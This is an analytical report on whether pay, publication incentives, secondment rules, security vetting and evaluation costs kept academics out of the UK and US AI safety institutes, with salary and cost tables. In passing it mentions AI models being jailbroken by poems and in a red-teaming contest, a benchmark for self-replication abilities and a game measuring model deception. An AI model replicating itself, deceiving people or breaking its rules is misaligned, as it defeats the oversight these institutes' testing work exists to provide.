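Outside senior leadership, UK AISI's salaries in 2026 run from £65,000 to £145,000. Each consists of a civil service base salary and a "technical allowance," which staff can spend as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension. The table shows the salary bands from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, with the pension contribution calculated from the base.

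| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

Without the allowance, these jobs would pay about as much as university ones. The base salary at level 3 is near the lower end of what British postdocs earn, and the allowance adds at least £25,000. The pension is less generous than it looks because the allowance does not count towards it. The employer contributes between 14% and 18% of total salary, including the allowance.

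In its *Research Director* (2025) advertisement, the AI Security Institute said it would consider paying more than its usual range for senior technical staff, which was £105,000 to £145,000. It listed experience as an academic lab director among the qualifications it would accept.

All these figures are from 2025 and 2026. The Taskforce may have paid less in its first months, so they are only a rough guide to what an academic could have earned there in 2023.

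### What the American institute pays

In December 2025 the American centre sought a research scientist with expertise in evaluation methods, at a salary of $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Two advertisements from February 2026, NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) and NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, listed a range of $121,785 to $197,200. The second job is the closest to testing new models. NIST's *AI TEVV Developer Job in Gaithersburg, MD* (2026) listed a much lower range, $57,736 to $101,097, for a junior testing post.

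NIST has its own pay-for-performance system, but its top salary in 2025 was the same as that of the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff below executive rank. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, describes how agencies can pay more than that. They can give awards of up to $10,000 a year, or $25,000 if the government's personnel office agrees, and bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with the same approval. Salary, awards and bonuses together cannot exceed $250,600, the top of the pay scale for executives. The personnel office could lift that limit for particular AI jobs by granting them "critical position pay."

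Direct-hire authority also lets agencies hire faster when candidates are scarce, but it does not raise the salary. NIST used it for the agent security post, so its staff did not have to rate and rank the applicants or give preference to veterans.

Two of the American conditions probably keep out more academics than the pay does. The centre requires US citizenship for the research scientist post, which excludes the many foreign researchers in American computer science departments. UK AISI, by contrast, can hire almost any nationality for technical work. The agent security post requires at least a year of relevant experience, such as building software that evaluates AI models or doing research in adversarial machine learning, and education cannot substitute for it. A recent PhD from a machine learning group could probably meet that condition, but an excellent experimental psychologist could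 not.

### What universities pay

Most British universities share a pay scale of numbered points. Birkbeck's *Single Pay Spine for HE Academic and Professional Services Staff 2025-2026* gives £38,784 for point 30 and £44,746 for point 35, and many postdocs are between the two. Lecturers are usually a few points higher. Each point adds about 3%, so a lecturer between points 37 and 44 would earn roughly £47,000 to £58,000. This is an estimate, since universities assign jobs to points differently and those in London tend to pay extra. It is close to the range of £41,997 to £56,000 for staff outside London in Imperial College London's *Payscale for Teaching grades*.

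The pay gap with government is unlikely to close soon. The universities' final offer for August 2026 was a 2% rise at every point on the pay scale, and two of the five unions had rejected it by July, according to the University of Sussex's *Update on national pay negotiations* (2026). The offer would add less than £1,200 to the pay of a lecturer on £58,000.

Most British professors are paid above the shared scale, and each university sets their pay individually, so there is no comparable figure for them. But a professor earning £105,000 or less would not take a pay cut by joining UK AISI's senior technical staff, even at the bottom of the pay range.

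American departments pay much better. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, part of its annual Taulbee survey of computing departments, reports median salaries of $131,032 for assistant professors and $203,943 for full professors in 2025. The median postdoc earned $66,504. The professors' salaries cover nine months, and many professors add summer pay from research grants. Two months of it at the same rate would bring the median assistant professor to about $160,000 and the median full professor to about $249,000.

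### What companies pay, and where new PhDs go

*Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector*, from the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), gives the salaries that new PhDs with firm job plans expected in 2024. In computing, the median was $180,000 in industry, $100,000 in academia and $70,000 for a postdoc. NCSES counts government and non-profit employers as industry, so the median for companies alone may be a little higher. The industry figure also probably leaves out shares, which can be a large part of what an AI company pays.

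Many employers offer less than that. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* summarises a survey of 150 organisations by NACE, an American association concerned with graduate hiring. The organisations expected to pay new engineering PhDs an average of $117,375 in 2026 and computer science PhDs slightly more. The lowest salary for the American centre's research posts is therefore about the same as an ordinary starting offer.

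The frontier companies are a different job market. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies at more than $500,000, based on the pay website Levels.fyi. It also repeats a report that Meta offered as much as $1.5 billion to a recruit for its "superintelligence" group. The think tank was arguing for higher federal pay, so it had a reason to choose striking comparisons. The $500,000 figure is still a useful rough guide to what a tester could earn at a leading company, but the Meta offer concerns very few people.

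In the United States and Canada, about 63% of new AI PhDs who graduated in 2024 went into industry and 32% into academia, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Government's share was below 5% every year from 2010 to 2024. An institute that recruited at random from the 2024 graduates would have found about two in industry for every one in academia, so it would be expected to hire more people from companies even without any bias or difference in pay.

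### Four people compared

The table compares four people who might consider a testing job. It assumes UK AISI would hire a postdoc at level 3 or 4 and a lecturer at level 4 or 5. The company figures range from the median pay for new American PhDs to the median pay at AI companies. The British rows convert these figures at about $1.34 to the pound, though companies probably pay less in London.

| Person | Present pay | Government pay | Company pay | Effect of joining government |
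|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK postdoc | £39,000–45,000 | £65,000–95,000 | £134,000 to over £370,000 | Raise of £20,000–56,000 |
| UK lecturer | £47,000–58,000 (estimate) | £85,000–115,000 | £134,000 to over £370,000 | Raise of £27,000–68,000 |
| US assistant professor | $131,000, or $160,000 with summer pay | $122,000–197,000 | $180,000 to over $500,000 | Anything from a cut of $38,000 to a raise of $37,000, counting summer pay |
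| New US PhD with a company offer | Student stipend | $122,000–197,000 | $180,000 to over $500,000 | At best $17,000 more than a $180,000 offer; at least $300,000 less than a $500,000 one |

The two British academics would get a large raise by joining the government at any level they are likely to be offered. The American assistant professor would earn about the same, and an American postdoc would nearly double her salary. An American full professor would usually take a cut, because the median nine-month salary for full professors is already above the top of the centre's range. Pay is therefore a reasonable explanation for why the centre has no senior American academics on its permanent staff. But low pay need not have kept them from working there, because an existing federal scheme lets universities lend staff to the government and share the cost.

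Pay matters even less for some other specialists that testing teams need. New American psychology PhDs earned a median salary of $97,000 in industry and $71,000 in academia, while new biology PhDs earned $120,000 and $71,000. Starting salaries for research posts at the American centre are higher than all four medians. A psychologist who could design an uplift study, or a biologist who could write its tasks, would earn more in government than in most of the other jobs open to her, provided she met the conditions.

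Low pay does not explain why university specialists in language and evaluation do not appear among UK AISI's early leaders, since most of them would have earned more by joining. The institute also hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who would have been nearly impossible to recruit if salary had decided who joined. Leung "took a big pay cut" to join, according to Perrigo, a TIME journalist. The New York Times reported that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty" in government.

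### Job security, shares and consulting

A higher salary is worth less if the job is temporary. Many of UK AISI's well-paid technical posts last 24 months, while a lecturer usually has a permanent job. A lecturer who took one of these posts at level 4 would earn between £54,000 and £96,000 more before tax over the 24 months, or roughly one to two years of a lecturer's salary. That would fairly compensate her for the risk of some months without work, but not for losing the prospect of a long academic career. A postdoc has less to lose because her current contract is also temporary.

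The American terms are harsher. The agent security appointment can be extended for up to four years, but a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial. Her employment then ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her advances the public interest.

University jobs have also become less secure. England's university regulator has forecast that more institutions could fall into deficit if student numbers stay at their 2025 level, according to a document on the 2026 pay round from EIS, one of the unions. In the US departments that the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* follows from year to year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025 and full professors by 5.4%, though the departments expected to hire more assistant professors the following year.

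Federal rules can require company staff who join the government to sell their shares in technology companies, a cost most academics do not face because they have no such shares. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the British government, where he works unpaid, and called the decision "expensive." Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to the New York Times.

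However, some academics have consulting income they could lose, which neither the Taulbee figures nor the British pay scale includes. Suppose an American assistant professor charges $2,000 a day for consulting. At the maximum government salary, she would earn $37,000 more than her university salary and summer pay combined, but losing 19 days of consulting a year would cancel that out. She might have to give up the consulting, especially if her clients were the companies whose models she tested. A British lecturer would lose money by moving to UK AISI only if she gave up at least £27,000 a year in outside income, and earning that much from outside work is probably unusual.

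### Does low pay select for people worried about AI?

Low pay can also affect which kinds of people take a job. A researcher who has a company offer of $500,000 and could earn at most $197,200 at the American centre will join the centre only if the work itself is worth more to her than the $302,800 a year she would give up. Few people value testing AI models that highly, and those who do are likely to believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that testing could help prevent it. An institute that hires from companies at government salaries will therefore end up with many people from the safety community, even if its recruiters have no preference for them.

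Hogarth's remark about a community waiting to serve fits this account, as do the pay cuts. The Taskforce also openly sought people with such motives. Its advertisement for a senior research engineer, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, asked for people who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work." Many university researchers who study bias or misinformation would recognise themselves in the first half of that phrase, but "long-term implications" is closer to the language of the safety community. UK AISI's careers page still lists "mission-first owners" first among the people who do well there.

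Most academics, however, would earn more at UK AISI. A British postdoc on £44,746 with no company offer would gain at least £20,000 by moving there. She would be financially better off even if she were indifferent to AI risk or found the work a little dull. These salaries therefore filter out company researchers who lack a sense of mission, but not academics who lack one.

An objection is that academics have also accepted low pay, for reasons unconnected with AI risk. They may want to choose their own problems, teach, or avoid working for companies. Among new American computing PhDs in 2024 who had definite plans to work or train in the country, about a quarter took postdocs, according to NCSES's *Postgraduation trends*. Of the rest, 28% took academic jobs, up from 19% in 2022. In all, about 46% started on a path where the median salary was $100,000 or less, compared with $180,000 in industry.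 Some had no company offer to refuse, but many probably did. If so, the institutes could have found people willing to forgo a company salary without turning to the safety community.

The objection shows that people accept lower pay for reasons other than worry about AI, but not that the academics would have come. Suppose a British postdoc on £45,000 has turned down £134,000 from a company. Other things being equal, university life must be worth at least £89,000 a year to her. UK AISI can offer her at most £95,000 at level 4, a raise of £50,000, which is £39,000 too little to make up for losing university life. She will move only if she cares about the institute's mission or if it provides some of what she likes about the university. Worry about AI gives a safety researcher as much reason to accept low pay at the institute as anywhere else, but an academic's reason may apply only at a university.

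The selection effect is probably real for company researchers and for the academics companies most want, including many specialists in language models. It is weak for everyone else in universities, where the institute had more choice over whom it attracted. UK AISI now advertises freedom to pursue research without commercial pressure, opportunities to publish, and early access to models, which should appeal to academics who care little about the mission. Hogarth's pitch in 2023 was that government could compete only on mission, which made sense for people with offers from OpenAI. For a postdoc on £40,000, the salary would also have been an attraction, at least on the present pay scale.

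## Did publication rules and academic careers keep them out?

Universities reward published research, but much of a government tester's work stays private. That probably discouraged early-career faculty from joining full-time, especially American assistant professors waiting for a tenure decision. It explains less well why other academics stayed away, because professors could serve while keeping their university jobs, and doctoral students and postdocs could still publish at UK AISI. The same career rules also apply in every field, so they cannot explain why the institutes attracted university researchers who worried about AI risk but apparently few who specialised in testing language models.

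### What universities reward and what testers produce

Universities judge researchers mainly by the papers they publish and how often others cite them. Papers also help win grants, which pay for the doctoral students and postdocs who do much of the work for the next papers. A researcher who publishes little for two years may therefore lose more than two years' output, because she is left with fewer students and a weaker case for her next grant.

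Timing matters most in the United States, where an assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and normally has to leave if the university turns her down. If she publishes four papers a year, she will have 24 by the time of the decision. If she spends two of those years in government and publishes one paper in each, she will have 18. Some universities don't count leave toward the six years, which would remove much of the disadvantage. British universities no longer give new staff tenure, but lecturers serve a probation period, and promotion panels look at a similar record.

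Government testing often produces private reports rather than papers. When staff at the AI Security Institute find a weakness in a model's safeguards, they tell the developer and suggest ways to fix it. A university group that found the same weakness would write a paper about it, as the Italian researchers who wrote their requests as poems presumably did.

Much of the work is also repetitive. Ilott and Leung wrote that building the institute's sets of tests took thousands of hours, and that staff regularly run them on publicly available models to track what the best systems can do. Conference reviewers look for something new, so a test may make a good paper only the first time it is run, even though later runs may be just as useful to a minister who wants to know whether models have become more dangerous.

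Someone also has to maintain the testing software. The AI Security Institute's platform, Inspect, is free, and other governments and some leading AI developers have adopted it. In June 2026 the institute released more of its evaluation software, along with an engineering "playbook." A university may credit a researcher for writing a popular tool, but fixing its bugs every month brings her few citations.

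### What UK AISI publishes

Ilott and Leung said the institute could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. For example, a detailed account of which steps in making a weapon a model gets right could help someone trying to make one. But the AI Security Institute promises recruits "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally," and pays for conferences and outside collaborations.

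The institute does publish a fair amount. AISI (2025) announced it would present ten papers that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Several came directly out of testing. One introduced RepliBench, a benchmark for the abilities a model would need to copy itself. Another reported on a public contest the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which 2,000 participants got AI agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times. A third described a social game for measuring how well models deceive.

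Another of the ten was a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that popular ones often do not reliably measure what they are supposed to. University evaluation specialists have worked on this question of construct validity for years. The institute also helped write a checklist for building agent benchmarks and hosted a full-day workshop on evaluation. A specialist in these subjects could have joined the institute and kept publishing in her own field.

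The announcement names some partner organisations but not the authors or their universities, so it does not show how many of the ten papers had university co-authors. At least one probably did. The institute wrote a paper with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, on filtering harmful material out of a model's training data. This appears to be the work that Christ Church's *OPEN-SOURCE AI SAFETY* (2025) attributes to researchers from Oxford, EleutherAI and the institute, with Yarin Gal as senior author. The total is probably higher, because the institute said it had "contributed to" or "collaborated in" three other papers without naming its partners.

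Ten papers is about one for every ten technical staff. A university group of ten researchers would probably hope for more than one paper at the conference, but many of the institute's staff are engineers, and some of its research appears elsewhere, such as its persuasion study in *Science*. An academic who joined could therefore expect to publish, but probably less than before. A new method would also be easier to publish than the results of using it on an unreleased model.

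Secrecy alone is unlikely to have kept many academics away. AI companies also keep a lot of their research private, yet most new AI PhDs in North America go into industry, and few of them expect a tenure committee to judge their record later. Publication matters more to an academic who wants to return to a university after two years in government, as many of the institutes' temporary posts would require.

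### Keeping a university job

Academics who keep their university posts while working for the government have less to lose. The clearest example is Gal, who remained an associate professor at Oxford when the Frontier AI Taskforce appointed him. He also taught at Christ Church and held a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, according to *Yarin Gal*, a speaker biography from the Peruvian university UCSP. The Taskforce did not announce how many days he would work or who would pay him.

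The arrangement evidently let Gal continue publishing. He was still a research director in May 2024, though the institute's careers page now lists him as a former one. But few academics are in his position. The head of an established group can leave some daily supervision to postdocs, while a new lecturer usually has no postdocs. It is also easier to plan research and review results part-time than to run a test in the week before a model's release.

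Krueger instead served for a short time. In a February 2024 report, Hogarth thanked him for "a brilliant six months" and announced that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing. Krueger therefore helped set up the organisation but left at about the time this testing, its most distinctive work, started.

Krueger's months in government did no visible harm to his academic career. According to *David Krueger*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, he is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and received a CIFAR AI research chair in 2025. The profile lists his time at the institute among his past positions. However, six months is a small part of an academic career, and because his research was already about AI safety, the experience may have helped him more than it would help a linguist.

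Sabbaticals could have provided a similar spell. Many universities give established staff a term or a year without teaching, usually after several years of service, and keep paying some or all of their salary, so the cost to the government can be low. But universities give sabbaticals for research and expect publications from them, and academics generally have to arrange them well ahead. Most professors could not have rearranged their year in the few months before the November summit.

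The institute was willing to wait longer for recruits once the summit was over. Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that he agreed to join in December 2023 and started in April 2024. A professor could have finished a term's teaching in that time. The institute also offers secondments and consulting contracts, according to its careers page, although nobody on the Civil Service Commission's list joined through either.

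### Borrowing academics in the United States

American law gives the government several ways to borrow academics. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, discusses how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency, including by these routes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI produced the report together. The table compares three existing routes with the reserve of experts that the report proposes.

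| Route | Who pays | How long it lasts | Time to arrange | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | University, government or both | Up to two years, with one extension of up to two more | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Cannot supervise federal staff; university can end the loan at any time |
| Appointment reserved for university faculty | Government | Up to 130 working days a year | Weeks or months | Only faculty members qualify |
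| Expert or consultant appointment | Government, up to about $163,000 a year; or the university, if the expert waives government pay | Up to two years if more than half-time; no limit for occasional work | Can be short, but internal reviews may slow it | Cannot do work that the agency's regular staff already do |
| National AI Reserve Corps (proposed) | Government while on duty, with employers encouraged to add to it | Up to 130 days a year | Days or weeks, after advance clearance | Designed for emergencies |

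The Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits testing best. A borrowed professor could lead a project for two years, and a foundation could pay for it by giving money to her university. Only non-profit and public organisations can lend staff under the Act, which gives universities an advantage over AI companies. The American institute could have borrowed staff from Stanford but not from Anthropic. It could also have borrowed from non-profits in the safety community, such as METR and Redwood Research, so universities had no advantage over them.

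A three-to-six-month wait would not have ruled out such loans either. The Commerce Department named most of the American institute's leaders three to five months after the government announced the institute. If the department had begun arranging loans right after the announcement, the first academics could have arrived around when those leaders were named.

Getting the university's permission may be harder. One expert consulted for the report said that academics can struggle to get leave from their institutions for this kind of service, even in normal times and with advance notice. A department that lends a professor has to find someone else to teach her courses, and her students still need a supervisor. The university may get some prestige in return, but the testing is done for the government.

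An appointment reserved for faculty doesn't require a formal agreement between the agency and the university. It is limited to 130 working days, about half a working year. A professor who worked full-time for 13 weeks in the summer would use 65 of those days and could work five days every three weeks for the rest of the year. That would be enough to design a test or analyse results, but she might be teaching when a developer offered access to a new model.

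Agencies can also classify people who work 130 days a year or less as "special government employees." These employees face somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules and can keep an outside salary while the government pays them, so some academics could earn more during their government service than before, if their universities agreed.

A serious drawback of the expert and consultant route is that a professor could not simply help run the centre's usual tests, because its regular staff already do that. She could still design a new kind of evaluation and lead the project that brought her in. The rule would push academics towards more original work, which is also most likely to help their careers.

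### The proposed reserve

O'Brien and colleagues propose that the government recruit and clear a reserve of experts before an emergency. Members would keep their normal jobs and train together, perhaps twice a year, until the government called them up. They suggest holding the training alongside major AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway. They would prefer Congress to create the reserve, partly because Congress could then allow higher pay.

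The reserve would fit around an academic career better than a two-year post. The authors think the university calendar leaves gaps for temporary service, and that doctoral students and postdocs do not yet have company shares that could create a conflict of interest. But the authors doubt that a university would let a large part of its AI faculty leave at once on short notice.

The proposed reserve is meant for emergencies, such as an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid, so it would not supply permanent testers. It might still help with pre-deployment testing, because part of that work also comes in short bursts. A professor who had clearance and already knew the centre's software could join for a week or two when a new model arrived. Routine maintenance would need permanent staff.

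### Vetting and nationality

UK AISI can sponsor visas for foreign technical recruits, and not every post requires security vetting. For posts that do, the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten or more.

These rules affect members of the same university group differently. A student who moved to Britain for a doctorate will usually meet the two-year requirement before she finishes, but almost never the ten-year one. A professor could involve the whole group in research on, say, benchmark design, but for work that required Developed Vetting she might have to leave out most of her students and could not discuss the secret parts with them. This is a serious problem because students often run the experiments and need results they can put in a thesis.

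But the residence rules should, if anything, have made people at British universities easier to clear than recruits from abroad, so they are not a reason for the institute to prefer company researchers to academics. A foreign postdoc who has spent three years at Edinburgh already satisfies the two-year rule, while someone who arrives from a company in San Francisco may have no recent British residence.

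American rules are stricter. Only US citizens can get a security clearance, although the government can give non-citizens limited access in some circumstances. A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more.

According to a White House report cited by the Institute for Law & AI and its partners, people who were not US citizens earned 59% of the AI-related PhDs that American universities awarded in 2022. Only about four in ten of that year's graduates could therefore have applied for a citizens-only post such as the American centre's research scientist job. Under such a rule, the government may still be able to hire some members of a university group, but hiring the whole team is difficult, and the student who wrote the group's software might be ineligible.

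AI companies face the same difficulty because they also employ many foreign researchers. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners think researchers at safety non-profits may be more likely to be citizens than those at large technology companies, partly because small organisations are less able to sponsor visas. If so, citizenship rules give the safety community a modest advantage in American recruitment, even if nobody intended it. But the Institute and its partners did not count the citizens in each group, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

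### Which academics did these incentives deter?

Academics who turned the institutes down could give the best evidence, but they have little reason to write about it, and none appears to have done so publicly. Gal praises the chance to have "true impact" in a short endorsement on UK AISI's careers page, but this is recruitment material and does not mention papers or his arrangement with Oxford.

The fullest personal account, *Why I joined AISI*, is by Irving, a company researcher. He thought technical safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that too few senior researchers were helping governments respond. He had also felt uneasy at AI companies because safety work there could speed up AI development. When he asked what he would do at the institute if other people were already handling evaluations, someone replied, "What do you think?" He filled a whiteboard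 with ideas, and later spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

Irving did not discuss publication as a reason for or against joining. His freedom to choose his research would appeal to many professors, though the institute may not have offered it to everyone. That freedom also suggests that senior recruits could avoid much of the repetitive work that does little to advance an academic career.

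Career incentives are a poor explanation for a general shortage of senior academics, since Gal and Summerfield both became research directors. The incentives may better explain why senior academics tend to take part-time or short-term roles and leave the daily testing to others. A tenured professor can publish less for two years without losing her job, but her students and grants are good reasons not to leave her university entirely.

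The incentives are strongest for assistant professors and new lecturers, who most need to prove themselves and have the fewest people to cover for them. Krueger, an assistant professor, stayed for only six months, which fits this explanation. But he was also returning to advocacy, so his departure alone is weak evidence of the pressure on other early-career faculty.

For postdocs and doctoral students, the effect depends on what they want to do next. Those set on a professorship need papers soon and might reasonably prefer another university post, but those who expect to work for a company would lose little by joining an institute, and would get early access to models and a chance to publish. Many AI graduates expect to work for companies, so the institutes should have been able to recruit postdocs and doctoral students from university groups.

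Academics worried about AI risk may also have been more willing than others to publish fewer papers, much as company researchers with the same worry were probably more willing to accept low pay. This effect should be small for a six-month visit or a part-time appointment, since neither requires an academic to give up her university career. Benchmark specialists could have served on the same terms as Gal or Krueger if the institute had offered those terms.

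## Did universities lack the computing power and model access?

Most university groups could not have matched a government institute's testing on their own, because long agent evaluations have become expensive and companies show their unreleased models to very few outsiders. But academics who join an institute can use its budget and model access straight away, so their university's lack of resources is a poor reason not to hire them. That lack may still have hurt their chances of being hired indirectly, since researchers who can't afford long tests get less practice at running them.

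### What testing consumes

Complaints about university computing are often about training, which means using huge amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, or weights. Training requires many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. Testers do not have to train such a model. At most they retrain an existing one to bring out an ability, which takes far less computing.

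Running an open model, whose weights anyone can download, is also cheaper than training one, but the tester's GPUs need enough memory to hold it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one good desktop card. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 of the 80-gigabyte cards found in university data centres. Testers can compress the weights to save memory, but this slightly changes the model they are testing.

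Closed models run only on computers that the developer controls. Testers send requests over the internet and pay for each token, so a university's GPUs don't help. Testers need money and some ordinary machines to host the websites or networks that an agent works in. Surveys of university GPUs therefore show how well academics could test open models but reveal little about whether they could test ChatGPT.

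### What one agent evaluation costs

The cost of testing a closed model is the number of tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token.

UK AISI has a set of 71 hacking challenges that require a model to break into a system and find a hidden "flag." According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the staff gave each model five attempts at every challenge, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 355 attempts and at most 17.75 billion tokens per model.

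AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) put the cost of an attempt under the same limit at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The table compares these figures with two list prices from September 2025, recorded in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). Google charged $0.10 per million tokens of text sent to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic charged $15 for the same amount sent to Claude Opus 4.1.

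| Price assumption | Cost per attempt | Cost of testing one model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's average | About $10 | About $3,550 |
| UK AISI's maximum | Under $60 | Under $21,300 |
| All 50 million tokens at $0.10 per million | $5 | $1,775 |
| All 50 million tokens at $15 per million | $750 | $266,250 |

The last figure is far above what the institute reported, for two likely reasons. Many attempts end early because the model finds the flag. An agent also resends the record of its work at each step, and companies usually charge much less for text their computers have just processed. Even an attempt that used all 50 million tokens and cost $60 would average only $1.20 per million tokens.

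Suppose a university group has a grant of $300,000 over three years. Most of it pays for a researcher and the university's overheads, which leaves perhaps $10,000 a year for calls to models. At UK AISI's average cost, the group could test two models a year on the hacking challenges. But the institute compared ten models, and testing that many would cost the group about $35,500, more than its allowance for all three years.

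Ten attempts at the 32-step network attack, at 100 million tokens each, would use a billion tokens and cost $1,200 at the discounted rate or $15,000 at the higher list price. A well-funded university group could have paid for these attempts, which produced the institute's best-known result, if Anthropic had let it use the model.

### Why a smaller budget gives a worse answer

A group can save money by giving a model fewer tokens, but it may then underestimate what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking challenges only when they had at least 10 million tokens. The institute also estimated the length of the longest task, in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. This was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A university that could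 afford only the lower limit would have given ministers a figure that was far too low.

However, the AI Security Institute used the lower limit until recently. For its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the hacking challenges. At $1.20 per million tokens, all 355 attempts would cost at most $1,065, so a university group could have afforded to run the same challenges in the same way on any public model for most of the institute's existence.

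That is becoming less true as models take on longer tasks. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At $1.20 per million tokens, one attempt at a week-long task would cost at least $1,200. Five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost at least $426,000, more than the entire grant imagined above.

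A larger token budget raises scores much more on some tests than on others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling the usual limit to 30 million tokens raised scores by only about 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added almost 12 points. A university group could safely save money on tests where a larger budget makes little difference, but someone has to pay for long runs to identify them. The institute is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, a statistical problem that university researchers could work on with a modest budget.

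### What university groups have been able to afford

At least one university could pay for large evaluations before the Taskforce existed. In 2022 a Stanford group released HELM, which tested 30 language models on 42 scenarios. Hugging Face estimates that the API calls and computing cost about $100,000 in total. HELM tested single answers rather than agents, but so did much early government testing.

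The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton, is the best public example for agents. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. They also had to write software to manage hundreds of rented machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Before that, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week.

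*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar total of $46,000 for a slightly later version of the leaderboard. It also reports that testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks cost a median of about $800. Both totals rely on HAL's own records, so a mistake in those records would affect both, although Hugging Face calls the second total an independent reproduction. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found three errors in the records, which HAL's maintainers confirmed. The paper warns that software that counts a call twice still produces a believable cost. The $40,000 is therefore a rough figure, but the true cost would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion that a strong university group could raise the money.

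Reliable results would be much harder to fund. HAL's total covers only one run of each combination of model and benchmark, and Hugging Face calculates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Researchers can cut a set of single questions to a hundredth of its size and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but for agent tasks the best methods so far cut the cost only to between a third and a half of the original. HAL has paused its tests of new models to work on reliability.

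Researchers elsewhere have had to limit their tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested commercial research agents on only 200 questions because of the cost, which was $200 for one of Google's agents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running one popular coding benchmark could cost thousands of dollars for some models. It concluded that such costs put benchmarking out of reach for academics and had helped private testing firms grow. The claim about academics is too strong for universities in general, given HELM and HAL, but it is probably accurate for a typical group that wants to test many models.

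### University GPUs and national machines

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed academics about the computing available to them in April 2024. A typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's computers at three out of five or lower, and some complained of waiting two or three days to use them. In 41% of cases, the university's cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which rules out running the largest open models.

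The most relevant result for testing closed models is that 85% had no budget for renting computers. Calls to a company's model are a separate expense, but a group that can't afford to rent computers may also struggle to pay for those calls.

The survey had only 50 respondents and is now more than two years old. They heard about it by word of mouth, on Twitter or in academic chat groups, and academics with poor facilities may have been more likely to respond. Conditions also varied widely. One respondent's college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster, while a Swiss initiative was about to give Swiss universities 10,000 Nvidia H100s, then among the best GPUs available.

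*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an American workshop, describes researchers who each start work on a single GPU and then queue for shared university machines. Some also needed to customise those machines but lacked the administrator rights to do so. That would especially inconvenience anyone building a simulated network.

The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, is the US government's main attempt to share computing, data and models with researchers outside the big companies. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues cited the pilot in *Expert Survey* (May 2025) as an example of the subsidised access to frontier models that they thought governments should support. Credits for calls to closed models would help university testers more directly than GPUs would.

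Britain's largest public investment in AI computing went to a university. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that Bristol would host Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs, and the complete machine opened in July 2025. Both academia and the public sector had far less computing power than industry in 2023. The Taskforce was short of GPUs too, so it planned to use Isambard-AI for its own research, such as large experiments on how models work internally. The machine doesn't give academics or officials access to closed models, which they can test only if the developers let them.

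### How Britain negotiated access

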